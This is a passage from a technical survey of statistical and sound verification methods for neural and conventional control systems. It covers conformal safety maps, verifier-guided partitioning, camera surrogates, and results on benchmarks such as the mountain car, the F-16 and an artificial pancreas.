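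A surrogate doesn't solve this problem unless one trusts its shape between the samples. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the fitting runs may miss rare unsafe points. If they do, the surrogate predicts too high a minimum, and the loop may label a region safe even though it contains failures. They suggest that risk measures, which estimate quantiles of ρ directly, may be more cautious in some cases. However, a 5 percent quantile can still be positive when 1 percent of the starts fail.

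Searching the safe regions for failures is also useful, because it can show the engineer what kind of failure the samples missed. A single failing run, however, does not contradict a claim of 95 percent safety.

### When the starts change

All of these guarantees assume that future starts follow the distribution the user supplied. If some starts in S are up to c times as likely as assumed, the failure rate can be up to c times as high. With c = 2, a 5 percent failure rate can become 10 percent. In the worst case, every future start comes from the part of S that fails.

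A claim about one region depends only on the distribution inside that region. Small regions help because a smooth density varies less across a small box than across all of Θ. Making a separate claim for each region also makes the map more robust than a single average. If at least 95 percent of starts in each safe region are safe, the same holds for all the safe regions combined, however often the system visits each one. The test with 59 runs from the whole safe area does not guarantee this, because the failures it allows could all lie in a region that the system later visits more often.

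Fan and colleagues reached a different result from an earlier study of a neural controller for a levitating magnet. The earlier study drew the reference position from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.7, and found that the requirement held with high probability. Fan and colleagues used a uniform distribution from 0.5 to 4. They labelled only the positions from 0.5 to 1.4 safe, and found that the interval for ρ was entirely negative between 1.4 and 2.7. They explain the difference by saying that statistical model checking can miss violations if the sampling is unlucky.

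That explanation is hard to accept. About 65 percent of the normal distribution lies between 1.4 and 2.7. If at least 95 percent of the uniformly distributed positions in that range fail, then at least 60 percent of the normally distributed ones fail, and a set of ten random runs would contain no failures about once in 10,000 attempts. Either one of the two results is wrong or the experiments differed in something besides the distribution.

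### From the simulator to the real system

The real system will also differ from the simulator. Hashemi and colleagues allow for this with a robust version of conformal inference, in which the user states how far the real distribution of errors may be from the simulated one. One measure of this distance is the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Coverage on the real system can then be at most τ lower than in simulation, so they require coverage of 1 − α + τ in simulation.

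In effect, α − τ replaces α. For α = 0.05, the minimum number of calibration runs rises from 19 to 49 when τ = 0.03 and to 99 when τ = 0.04. If τ is 0.05 or more, no finite margin is enough. The user has to supply τ, which simulations alone cannot determine.

Total variation can overstate the difference between a deterministic system and its simulation. If the real car always ends up a millimetre from its simulated position, no real run exactly matches the simulated run from the same start, and the distance between the two sets of runs can be 1 even though the difference is harmless. The theorem only requires comparing the errors, not the runs, and this usually gives a smaller distance.

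Bounding the difference in robustness directly may be easier. Suppose engineers know that the real car's position always stays within 0.02 of the simulated one. For a requirement such as "x > 0.45", taking minimums and maximums over time cannot magnify this difference, so ρ changes by at most 0.02. The loop could then label a region safe only if v_min − d is above 0.02, and a direct test could count a run as passing only if ρ is above 0.02.

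A map made beforehand will gradually become outdated if conditions keep changing during operation. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the margin while the system runs. Each time the prediction error stays within the margin, the method raises the miscoverage level slightly, which narrows the margin. After a larger error, it lowers the level by much more, and by more still if the system also violated its constraint badly. With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.01, each error within the margin raises the level by 0.0005, and each larger error without a bad violation lowers it by 0.0095. Starting from 0.05, six of these larger errors in a row bring the level below zero, and the method then uses the largest error considered possible as its margin.

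Wu and colleagues prove bounds on the long-run frequency of violations and on their average cost. These bounds do not depend on a fixed distribution, but they apply to averages over time, so they do not guarantee that a run from any particular starting state is safe.

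## Using the regression model to guide a sound verifier

A statistical method may label a region safe even though some of its starts fail. A sound verifier never does this, but it is slow, and it often reaches no verdict on a large region even if every start is safe. Regression can speed up the verifier without affecting its soundness if it is used only to choose which regions to check and where to cut them, while the verifier assigns every label. A wrong prediction can then waste time on an unhelpful check or cut, but it can't cause a wrong label.

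The surrogate μ̂ therefore needs no error margin d and no calibration set, and its runs don't have to be random draws. The number of regions no longer affects the guarantee either, since sound verdicts are correct however many there are. But the simulator can't be a black box, and if time is limited, a poor surrogate leaves more of Θ unknown.

Verification time is usually limited. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still call scalability the central obstacle for sound verifiers of neural control loops.

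*Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) applies the same division of labour to networks on their own. Its verifier, Marabou, proves properties of ReLU networks by splitting into cases. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so N of them give up to 2^N cases, and the order of the splits matters. Suppose two ReLUs receive 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is never negative. If the first is inactive, x₁ is at most zero, so the second must be inactive too, and that branch needs no more splits. If the verifier splits on the second ReLU first, the active branch forces the first ReLU to be active, but the inactive branch needs another split.

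Swisa and Katz trained a policy by reinforcement learning to choose Marabou's next split. On a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the policy reduced Marabou's average time by between 5.88 and 56.20 percent, depending on the test and on the standard rule it replaced. A bad choice by the policy would only have made Marabou slower.

### Interval bounds on robustness

To label a region, the verifier has to score all of the region's runs at once. It first computes a tube, which gives a range for every state variable at every time step. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) applies the rules of STL to these ranges. The minimum of the intervals [a, b] and [c, e] runs from the smaller of a and c to the smaller of b and e, and the maximum uses the larger of each pair instead. "Not" turns [a, b] into [−b, −a].

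Baird and colleagues prove that the robustness ρ of every run inside the tube lies in the resulting interval. If the whole interval is zero or above, every run satisfies the requirement, and if it is all negative, every run violates it. Otherwise the verdict is undefined.

Take a car that brakes behind a stationary vehicle. It must never hit the vehicle, and it must stop no more than 3.5 metres away. If g_t is the gap at step t and T is the last step, then

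ρ = min(lowest g_t during the run, 3.5 − g_T)

The parameters are the initial gap (6 to 8 metres), the initial speed (6 to 6.4 metres per second), the deceleration at full braking (8 to 10 metres per second squared) and a small constant deceleration (0.3 to 0.55). Each run has 20 steps of 0.1 seconds.

Suppose the verifier finds that the controller's first brake command lies between 0.4 and 0.6 of full braking for all these starts. The deceleration is then at least 8 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 3.5 and at most 10 × 0.6 + 0.55 = 6.55. After one step, the speed lies between 5.35 and 6.05, so the width of its range has grown from 0.4 to 0.7. The next step starts from this wider range. Over 20 steps, the tube for all of Θ becomes far too wide for the verifier to reach a verdict, so the region has to be split.

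Three smaller regions might give these results:

| Final gap in the tube (metres) | Interval for ρ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 2.1 | [0.8, 2.1] | satisfied |
| −0.3 to 1.2 | [−0.3, 1.2] | unknown |
| 3.6 to 4.4 | [−0.9, −0.1] | violated |

The car never reverses, so its smallest gap is also its final gap, and ρ can't exceed 1.75. The rules give an impossible upper end of 2.1 in the first row because they let the gap take a different value in each of the two parts of the formula.

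That does no harm here, but the same kind of looseness can prevent a verdict on an "eventually" requirement. Suppose every run passes through a goal area, some at step 10 and others at step 12. If the whole tube is never inside the goal at a single step, the lower bound on ρ is negative even though every run succeeds. The verifier then has to split the region until each piece's tube lies entirely inside the goal at some step.

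### Replacing the camera

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, verify controllers that steer by camera images. In the first version, posted in December 2025, they checked a uniform grid of regions. They added a guided search in a revision of November 2026.

With a camera, the closed loop becomes

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, C(P(x_t)))

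where the camera P turns the state into an image and the controller C turns the image into an action. No one can write down an equation for P, so a verifier can't analyse this loop. Geng and colleagues replace the camera with a small neural network that draws a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels from the state. They train it on pairs of states and real images. The training penalises differences between the pixels, and also differences between the controller's actions on the generated and the real image.

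Earlier image generators also took random inputs, which produced different pictures of the same state. A verifier has to allow for every value of these inputs, although they have no physical meaning. Without these inputs, Geng and colleagues got intervals for ρ that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower for the same starting regions.

The tightness of the verifier's bounds also depends on how it bounds the two networks. Interval arithmetic keeps only a range for each neuron. Suppose one neuron computes θ + 1, another computes θ, and the output is their difference, which is always 1. For θ between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [1, 2] and gets [0, 2]. Linear bound propagation instead bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input, so the two θs cancel and the result is exactly 1.

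### How the guided search works

A verifier can fail to label a region for two reasons. The region may contain both passing and failing starts, so that no single label is correct, in which case the best cut follows the boundary between the outcomes. Or all its starts may have the same outcome but the tube is too wide to prove it, in which case the best cut is the one that narrows the tube most.

Geng and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to ρ from 1,000 simulated runs, which takes about 1.5 seconds. The process then guides the search in three ways:

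- It sets the order of the queue, which depends on a region's volume and its predicted margin. A large region where ρ is probably far from zero is a good candidate for an early check, because one call may settle a large part of Θ.
- It identifies regions whose outcome is too uncertain for a verdict to be likely. The program splits these without calling the verifier.
- If its mean μ̂ is positive in one part of a region and negative in another, the program cuts the region across the predicted boundary.

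If the regression model wrongly predicts both outcomes in a region that the verifier could have settled, the program skips the call and splits the region, which leads to at least two calls instead of one. If the model misses a small area of failures, the verifier returns "unknown" and the program has to split the region after all. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes an earlier skipping rule that avoids the first mistake. The rule evaluates the network at the corners of a region and skips the call if the actions there differ, because the verifier could not have returned a single action for that region.

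Each remaining unknown region probably has a single outcome but a tube that is too wide. The program uses further simulations to estimate which dimension most changes the controller's actions, then cuts the region along that dimension, which may hardly affect ρ. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the cart's initial velocity has little effect on whether the requirement holds. But the velocity moves the cart, so a wide range of velocities gives a wide range of images at the next steps, and the verifier has to allow for a wide range of actions.

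The statistical loop never needs to split a region along a parameter that doesn't affect ρ, but a sound verifier may have to, because the label it gives a region depends on how tightly it can bound the runs as well as on their outcomes.

### Results with a fixed time budget

Geng and colleagues tested the search on four systems. The mountain car and a pendulum each had two parameters and a budget of 400 seconds. CartPole and the braking car each had four parameters and a budget of 800 seconds. The table gives the percentage of Θ still unknown at the end, averaged over three repeats.

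| Method | Mountain car | Pendulum | CartPole | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, interval arithmetic | 27.49 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 89.11 |
| No guidance, linear bounds | 0.94 | 22.68 | 27.46 | 87.21 |
| Gaussian process, cut every dimension | 1.01 | 20.44 | 21.88 | 80.55 |
| Gaussian process, cut the widest dimension | 1.01 | 12.64 | 17.94 | 76.39 |
| Gaussian process, cut where ρ varies most | 1.01 | 4.29 | 63.36 | 60.96 |
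| Gaussian process, cut where the current action varies most | 1.01 | 7.85 | 86.11 | 83.25 |
| Greedy simulation guidance | 0.94 | 37.37 | 33.29 | 96.28 |
| Gaussian process, action-guided cuts | 1.01 | 4.31 | 8.18 | 55.55 |

The first method used interval arithmetic, and all the others used linear bounds. Interval arithmetic settled nothing for the pendulum or CartPole, even with 68,437 and 132,689 verifier calls respectively, so a finer partition can't make up for a loose verifier.

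On CartPole, action-guided cuts left 8.18 percent of Θ unknown, compared with 21.88 percent when every dimension was cut at once. Part of this improvement came from making fewer regions. Halving all four dimensions produces 16 regions, and halving only the widest one already lowered the unknown share to 17.94 percent. Only the action-guided search settled 90 percent of Θ within the time limit, taking 556 seconds.

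How often each rule split each dimension explains much of the difference. The rule that follows ρ made 6 percent of its splits along the cart's velocity, compared with 34 percent for the action-guided rule. For the braking car, the action-guided rule made 53 percent of its splits along brake strength or the constant deceleration, which don't appear in the image but change the gap in later images. The rule based only on the current action never split along either of these or the cart's velocity.

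*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, also notes that cuts along different dimensions can improve a bound by very different amounts.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) introduced greedy simulation guidance. This method simulates runs from random starts, finds the region whose computed tube extends furthest beyond those runs, and halves that region. It is a sensible way to get a tight tube for the whole of Θ, but it doesn't account for whether the extra width affects any verdict. On the pendulum and the braking car, it left more of Θ unknown than using no guidance.

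The headline figure overstates the Gaussian process's contribution. When every dimension was cut both with and without it, the Gaussian process lowered the share of Θ left unknown from 27.46 to 21.88 percent on CartPole and from 22.68 to 20.44 percent on the pendulum. On the mountain car, it reduced verifier calls by 22 percent but left slightly more of Θ unknown. The larger gains on the four-parameter systems came from comparing actions to choose which dimension to cut, which needs simulations but no regression model. The exception is the pendulum, where choosing the dimension by predicted ρ worked equally well.

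Comparing actions took up most of the 70 seconds of simulation in the CartPole budget and most of the 112.5 seconds for the braking car. The program made about 16 verifier calls per second on CartPole, so it could have made about 1,100 more calls in those 70 seconds.

Even the best method left more than half of the braking car's Θ unknown, although about 80 percent of the car's starts satisfy the requirement. Geng and colleagues traced most of the excess width of the tubes to the image generator and controller, not to the equations of motion. Depending on the system, these two networks caused 83 to 96 percent of the excess in regions a tenth as wide as Θ in each dimension, and 36 to 62 percent in regions a hundredth as wide.

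CLIPPER, the algorithm of Akinwande and colleagues, tightens these bounds by splitting the controller's neurons and the range of states at later steps, as well as the starting region. It analyses all the steps as a single graph, which preserves relations between them that a step-by-step tube loses.

### From the image generator to the real camera

The verdicts of Geng and colleagues hold only for the loop that uses the image generator in place of the real camera. On the braking system, the runs of the two loops differed by 4.45 percent of the state range. If that percentage applied to a gap that shrinks from 8 metres to zero, the difference would be about 0.36 metres, a fifth of the highest possible ρ. A "satisfied" verdict with a lower bound of 0.1 would then give little assurance about the real car. The 4.45 percent was also measured on sampled runs, so other runs could differ by more.

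The first version of the paper tried to account for this gap with a conformal margin. Geng and colleagues simulated both loops from random starts, recorded the largest difference between them in each run, and widened the verifier's final states by the 95 percent conformal bound on these differences. For CartPole the bound was 0.093. The pole has to stay within 0.209 radians (12 degrees) of vertical, so widening the range of angles by 0.093 on each side used up almost half the tolerance. The share of successful regions that the method could confirm fell from 85 to 13 percent for CartPole, from 93 to 65 percent for the pendulum, and only from 96 to 94 percent for the mountain car.

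Some of that loss was avoidable, because the method summed the difference between two runs over all state variables, then widened each variable by the full sum. A separate margin for the angle would have been smaller.

The margin also makes the final claim statistical again. The 95 percent figure applies to the initial set as a whole, not to each region in it. The revised version drops this step and leaves the transfer to the real system for future work.

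A second gap exists even without a camera. Sound verifiers usually analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the verifier's verdict therefore need not hold for the deployed network.

### Learning the parameters and verifying the result

*Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, July 2026) also uses a learned step to generate candidates and a sound step to accept or reject them. The method looks for one set of model constants with which the system satisfies an STL requirement from every starting condition in a given box, rather than for a map. If Θ includes both the constants and the starting conditions, the method certifies a thin slice of Θ, with a single value for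 each constant and a range of starting conditions.

The search begins with 128 random candidates and ranks them by their lowest robustness over many starts. It then improves the best ones by gradient descent. The kinks in ρ make this unstable, so Beaudin and colleagues add three aids:

- A small neural network joins the equations of motion during training and smooths the problem. A penalty on its size makes it shrink again as the constants improve.
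- The loss concentrates on the 5 percent of starts with the lowest robustness.
- A buffer stores starts that have failed, and each round of training reuses 32 of them.

Training doesn't guarantee that the requirement holds, so Beaudin and colleagues follow it with a sound check. They remove the neural network, put the learned constants into the original equations, and use CORA to compute the states reachable from the whole box of initial states and check the requirement on them. This check covers every moment of the run. Training sampled the state only once a second, even for a system that runs for just 5 seconds, so it could easily have missed a violation between samples.

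The experiments covered a quadrotor with 6 unknown constants, a gene network with 18 and an enzyme activity model with 14. Many candidates never reached a satisfying result. With 200 extra rounds of training, one of 12 candidates succeeded for the gene network, and all did for the enzyme model. CORA still verified the best candidate for each of the three systems. In the enzyme model, a standard benchmark, one concentration exceeds 4.5 with the usual constants but provably stays below that level with the learned ones.

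Eighteen parameters would be far too many for a map. Searching for a single good point is still feasible, but the result does not cover neighbouring values of the constants. The search also needs a fast simulator, because ranking the 128 candidates for the quadrotor over 262,144 starts each takes 33.5 million runs. A neural controller would make the final check much harder, and none of the three systems contains one.

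*Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) describes a related scheme for systems that move at random between a finite number of states. An optimiser solves a simplified, linear version of the problem to propose parameter values, and an exact model checker tests each proposal before the optimiser makes the next one. The checker's results also guide the search, because the optimiser has to stay closer to its last good values when a proposal is no improvement. This made the search several orders of magnitude faster than using the optimiser alone, and it worked for models with tens of thousands of parameters. Beaudin and colleagues run their sound check only once, at the end, so a failed check would not guide any further search.

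## What the methods found on learned controllers and other test systems

Fan et al. and Qin et al. tested the conformal labelling loop on five simulated systems. The mountain car, lane-keeping car and levitating magnet have learned controllers, while the F-16 fighter and artificial pancreas have conventional ones.

### The mountain car and the lane keeper

Both cars have two parameters, and the loop used 100 simulations per region.

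| System | Parameters | Requirement | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | position −0.7 to 0.2, velocity −0.5 to 0.5 | pass 0.45 within 10 time units | 88.72% | 11.28% | 0.00% |
| Lane keeper, bounds | lateral deviation −0.3 to 0.3, yaw error −0.2 to 0.2 | yaw error stays within ±0.4 up to time 15 | 100% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Lane keeper, settling | same | lateral deviation stays within ±0.025 from time 2 to time 15 | 77.23% | 21.97% | 0.80% |

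In the mountain car model, gravity can pull the car back at up to 1.96 metres per second squared, while full throttle supplies only 1. Gravity is stronger than full throttle between positions −0.35 and 0.35, so a car at rest in the valley, near −0.52, must first build up speed. Qin and colleagues plot the finished map beside a dense grid of simulated starts, and the two look alike.

The lane keeper steers with a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-term reward of each action on a fixed list and picks the action with the highest estimate. The bounds requirement is lenient because the yaw error is at most 0.2 at the start and would have to at least double before a run failed.

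The settling requirement is much harder to label. Its robustness ρ is 0.025 minus the largest deviation after time 2, so it cannot exceed 0.025. A car that stays 0.3 off centre scores −0.275. Unless the surrogate predicts values above the 0.025 maximum, a region can be labelled safe only if d is below 0.025, a twelfth of the largest starting deviation. The loop labelled 77 percent of Θ safe, so the surrogate must have been quite accurate there. The 21.97 percent is an upper estimate of how much fails, because it includes small boxes with a single failing run.

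### The magnet and statistical model checking

The magnet's controller is a small neural network that moves the magnet to a reference position. The requirement limits the integral absolute error, the distance from the reference added up over the run, to 1.0. Fan and colleagues fitted a degree-2 polynomial and used 50 simulations per region with α = 0.05, so the margin d is the largest of 25 calibration errors. They labelled only references from 0.5 to 1.4 safe, about 26 percent of the range from 0.5 to 4. The interval for ρ was entirely negative between 1.4 and 2.7.

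*Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020), an earlier study, seemed to contradict this map. The two studies drew the reference from different distributions, but that alone could not explain the gap that Fan and colleagues describe. More likely, Fan and colleagues misread the earlier results as showing that the requirement held with high probability.

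The algorithm that Zarei and colleagues used tests whether the probability of success is below a threshold, but the caption of their results table refers to a formula with the probability above the threshold. For an error limit of 1.10, the table lists "false" at a threshold of 50 percent and "true" at 70 and 90 percent. These results can't mean "above", because a probability above 90 percent is also above 50 percent. They are consistent with "below", which would put the probability between 50 and 70 percent.

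On the same reading, fewer than half of the runs kept the error below 1.00. The test needed only 11 runs on average to establish this at the 5 percent significance level, compared with 120 at a limit of 1.10, where the decision was close, so the true share was probably well below half. Zarei and colleagues put the median error between 1 and 1.1, which also means that at least about half of the runs fail the 1.00 limit.

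The map makes a similar prediction. Zarei and colleagues cut their normal distribution off at 0.5 and 4, which puts 18 percent of references between 0.5 and 1.4, 66 percent between 1.4 and 2.7, and 16 percent above 2.7. If at least 95 percent of runs pass in the first range, at least 95 percent fail in the second, and any share may pass in the third, then between 17 and 38 percent pass overall. This is consistent with a success rate below half, which resolves the apparent contradiction between the two studies.

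Fan and colleagues warn that statistical model checking can give a wrong answer through unlucky sampling, but repeating the tests shows how often this happens. Zarei and colleagues repeated every test 100 times, and in their least consistent setting for the magnet, 92 repeats gave the same answer. Their method cannot show that the good references are the low ones.

In their mountain car test, they used a wider range of starts and a goal at 0.6 instead of 0.45. They needed about 88 runs on average to conclude, at the 5 percent level, that between 60 and 90 percent of starts reached the goal within 10 seconds. The map of Qin and colleagues probably took 48,500 runs, but it also shows where the failures are.

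Zarei and colleagues also tested a walking robot whose controller, with two layers of 400 neurons, was too large for the sound verifiers of the time. Each test took about 160 runs or fewer on average.

### Conventional controllers on an F-16

The F-16 model has 13 state variables, but each test varied only two starting values, again with 100 simulations per region.

| Test | Parameters | Requirement for 10 seconds | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
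|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-up | angle of attack −10° to 0°, pitch −30° to 0° | pitch rate at most 120° per second | 43.52% | 56.09% | 0.40% |
| Level flight | altitude 500 to 65,000 feet, speed 130 to 1,200 feet per second | angle of attack at most 35° | 67.18% | 32.81% | 0.00% |

In the pull-up test, the autopilot commands an upward acceleration of 5 g. Qin and colleagues deliberately changed the controller's settings to produce violations, so the 56 percent is not evidence about the original design. The changed settings also give the loop a long boundary to find, which is useful for testing the method.

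In level flight, the autopilot uses one linear controller, designed from a linear approximation of the aircraft, over a wide range of altitudes and speeds. The aircraft handles very differently at the two ends of that range, so it stalls in about a third of Θ. An engineer could use this map to decide where a second controller is needed. Only the map from the third F-16 test, on avoiding the ground, matched its reference grid poorly.

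### The artificial pancreas and its grid

The pancreas tests simulate an adolescent with type 1 diabetes who eats two to five meals a day. Blood glucose must stay below a limit for 24 hours. The loop used a minimum region size of half the width of Θ and only 10 simulations per region, which is too few for a valid 95 percent margin.

These are the only tests with published failure rates from a reference grid. The full set appears only in the revised paper by Fan and colleagues.

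| Meals | Glucose limit | Unsafe according to the loop | Unsafe on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 155 | 54.55% | 52.47% |
| 2 | 170 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 170 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 170 | 0% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 170 | 0% | 6.6% |

The two figures in the first row differ by only two percentage points, but this agreement may be partly luck. The loop's safe and unsafe shares equal 5/11 and 6/11 to two decimals, which suggests that the map has very few regions.

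The last three rows contradict the phrase "100% safe". Failures on 1.2 or 4.7 percent of the grid are compatible with a label that allows 5 percent to fail, but 6.6 percent is not. Such misses are easy to make with ten runs per region, because if 6.6 percent of starts in a region fail, ten random runs contain no failure about half the time.

The grid itself may overstate the failures by oversampling extreme meal times and sizes. The revised paper varies the time and size of each of five meals, which makes ten parameters. Even three values per parameter would take 59,049 simulations, and if those values were the minimum, middle and maximum, two thirds of each parameter's values would be extremes. Fan and colleagues do not state how fine their grid was.

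Qin and colleagues leave out the grid's figures for three or more meals. They count only the meal sizes as parameters and list a limit of 155 instead of 170 for those cases, although the results are the same. They suggest that eating smaller meals more often could help control blood glucose. The earlier grid does not support this, because every meal had the same range of sizes and the unsafe share rose with the number of meals.

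Comparing total shares is a weak check because a safe area wrongly labelled unsafe can cancel out an unsafe area wrongly labelled safe. Counting the failing grid points inside the regions labelled safe would be a better test. For the mountain car, the lane keeper and the F-16, the grids appear only as plots, so readers can compare the shapes but can't check the 95 percent figure. A grid also doesn't prove anything about the starting conditions between its points.

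### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Qin and colleagues also compared their labels with two risk measures from finance. Both use −ρ as the loss, so a bad run has a high loss.

- Value-at-risk at the 95 percent level is the smallest number that the loss does not exceed in at least 95 percent of runs. With its sign reversed, it is a robustness that at least 95 percent of runs reach.
- Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst 5 percent of runs.

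Suppose a region has 100 runs, and the six lowest robustness values are −0.50, −0.20, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Ninety-five runs score 0.20 or more, so value-at-risk gives a lower bound of 0.20 and the region looks safe. The region looks unsafe under conditional value-at-risk because the five worst runs average −0.08.

The conformal label can depend on which runs are in the calibration set. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.3 everywhere and no run scores above 0.5. With 50 calibration runs, d is the second-largest error. If the calibration set contains at most one of the two failing runs, d is no more than 0.25 and the region is labeled safe. If it contains both, which happens in about a quarter of random splits, d is 0.5 and the loop subdivides the region.

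Qin and colleagues compared the methods by counting the regions where the conformal interval gave a safe or unsafe label but the risk measure led to a different conclusion. One series of tests used the risk measures' lower bounds on robustness, which can cast doubt on a safe label, and the other used upper bounds, which can cast doubt on an unsafe one. The table gives the disagreements for value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) as a percentage of all regions.

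| Simulations per region | VaR, lower bound | CVaR, lower bound | VaR, upper bound | CVaR, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.57 | 9.68 | 71.43 | 56.25 |
| 10 | 15.00 | 4.92 | 46.43 | 29.03 |
| 50 | 6.01 | 10.08 | 27.66 | 25.97 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 2.45 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 2.18 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.59 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.43 | 1.46 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 1.50 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

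Qin and colleagues conclude that the methods disagree on less than 5 percent of regions and agree more often as the number of simulations increases. Disagreement is below 5 percent only with at least 100 simulations per region. The highest disagreement rate, 71.43 percent, is five regions out of seven, so the exact figure means little, but the rates at 50 simulations are based on 94 to 283 regions.

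The drop between 50 and 100 simulations may be due more to smaller regions than to the extra simulations. The number of regions rises at the same point, from a few hundred at most to about 2,400, and a surrogate usually fits a small region better. From 100 to 1,000 simulations, the number of regions hardly changes, but disagreement on the lower bounds keeps falling and disagreement on the upper bounds rises slightly.

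The percentages also look low because the total includes regions labelled unknown, which by definition can't count as disagreements.

The bounds themselves differ more often than the labels. At 100 simulations per region, in the series with lower bounds, the value-at-risk bound was below the conformal interval in 27.79 percent of regions and the conditional bound in 35.37 percent. For value-at-risk, this should not happen if the interval covers 95 percent of a region's starts, because at most 5 percent of them can then lie below it. Several things could explain it:

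- The conformal guarantee is an average. With 50 calibration runs, 28 percent of margins cover less than 95 percent of starts.
- The risk estimates are uncertain too. Qin and colleagues take value-at-risk directly from the sorted runs, with no allowance for sampling error.
- In this comparison they write the conformal interval as running from v_min to v_max, without d. If the program also left out d, the intervals were too narrow.

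For conditional value-at-risk, a simpler reason is that it depends on how bad the worst runs are, whereas a conformal margin can be unaffected by the size of a few very large errors. Qin and colleagues add that the surrogate's errors may be distributed differently from the robustness values, especially where the system is strongly nonlinear and the surrogate fits badly. They recommend investigating any region where the methods disagree.

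The printed formula for conditional value-at-risk is wrong. It adds up value-at-risk over levels from 0 to 95 percent, which leaves out the worst 5 percent of runs, when it should average over levels from 95 to 100 percent. The program probably used the correct version, because the bound on conditional value-at-risk was below the conformal interval more often than the bound on value-at-risk did, as expected of a stricter measure.

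Agreement between the two methods is limited evidence that a label is right, because both rely on random runs of the same simulator and can miss a small region of failures.

### Tests of learned policies in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of learned policies often involve more parameters, but few attach an error margin to each region as Li and colleagues did for driving scenarios. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses four parameters and 40-second runs to map the starting states from which controllers can balance a pendulum on a cart. One learned controller trained on a simplified linear model of the equipment and another on a more faithful model. When both controlled the more faithful model, the controller trained on it succeeded from a much larger region.

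The map uses 80,979 starting states, about as many as a grid with 17 points per dimension. It still has an apparent hole near the upright position, which the paper attributes to too few samples. The sampling also spread outwards from starting states that had already succeeded. This is a sensible way to look for the edge of the region, but the share of successes among these samples doesn't estimate a success rate, and the samples can't serve as a calibration set.

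*ROBOGATE* (2026) tests pick-and-place robot policies over eight parameters. Friction ranges from 0.05 to 1.2, the object's mass from 0.05 to 2 kilograms, and the number of obstacles from 0 to 5. The object's shape is one of four types. Shape has no numeric range for a box-splitting loop to halve, so the loop would need a separate map for each shape. Each run is recorded only as a success or one of four kinds of failure, which gives a regression model no margin to fit. Like the pendulum test, *ROBOGATE* concentrates its samples near the boundary.

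A safe region can also be stated simply as a set of operating limits. *RL-STPA* (2026), which applies a hazard analysis from systems engineering to reinforcement learning, concludes that its agent is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles that do not vary in size. These limits closely match the agent's training conditions. Operators can apply them easily, but they come with no stated probability of safety.

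Sakano and colleagues measured how retraining affected compliance with six STL requirements, some for a policy that plays a racing game and the rest for a mobile robot. The share of runs that satisfied a requirement rose by 43.8 percent on average, but the worst violation became milder for only three of the six. Without a map of robustness over the parameter space, a developer can't tell whether the remaining violations come from one set of conditions or are scattered.

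Even a correct map doesn't show whether a failing start is the controller's fault. An aircraft that starts too low and too steep will crash whatever the controller does, so retraining can't help. Yu and colleagues (2026) address this problem during training in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*. Their method searches for the starts from which some safe policy exists while it trains a policy to handle them. In the MuJoCo physics simulator, the resulting policies covered over 50 percent more of the difficult starts than policies from the best earlier method.

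They also point out that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over a chosen distribution of starts, so a policy can do badly on rare starts that a better policy would survive. The percentages on a map are often based on the same distribution, which makes these failures easy to overlook because they have a low total probability even where they fill a large part of Θ.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) makes the size of the safe region part of the training goal. An outer optimisation enlarges the region of scenarios, and an inner one searches for a policy that is safe throughout that region and maximises the worst-case reward. Without the outer step, a policy could meet the safety condition on a region too small to be useful.
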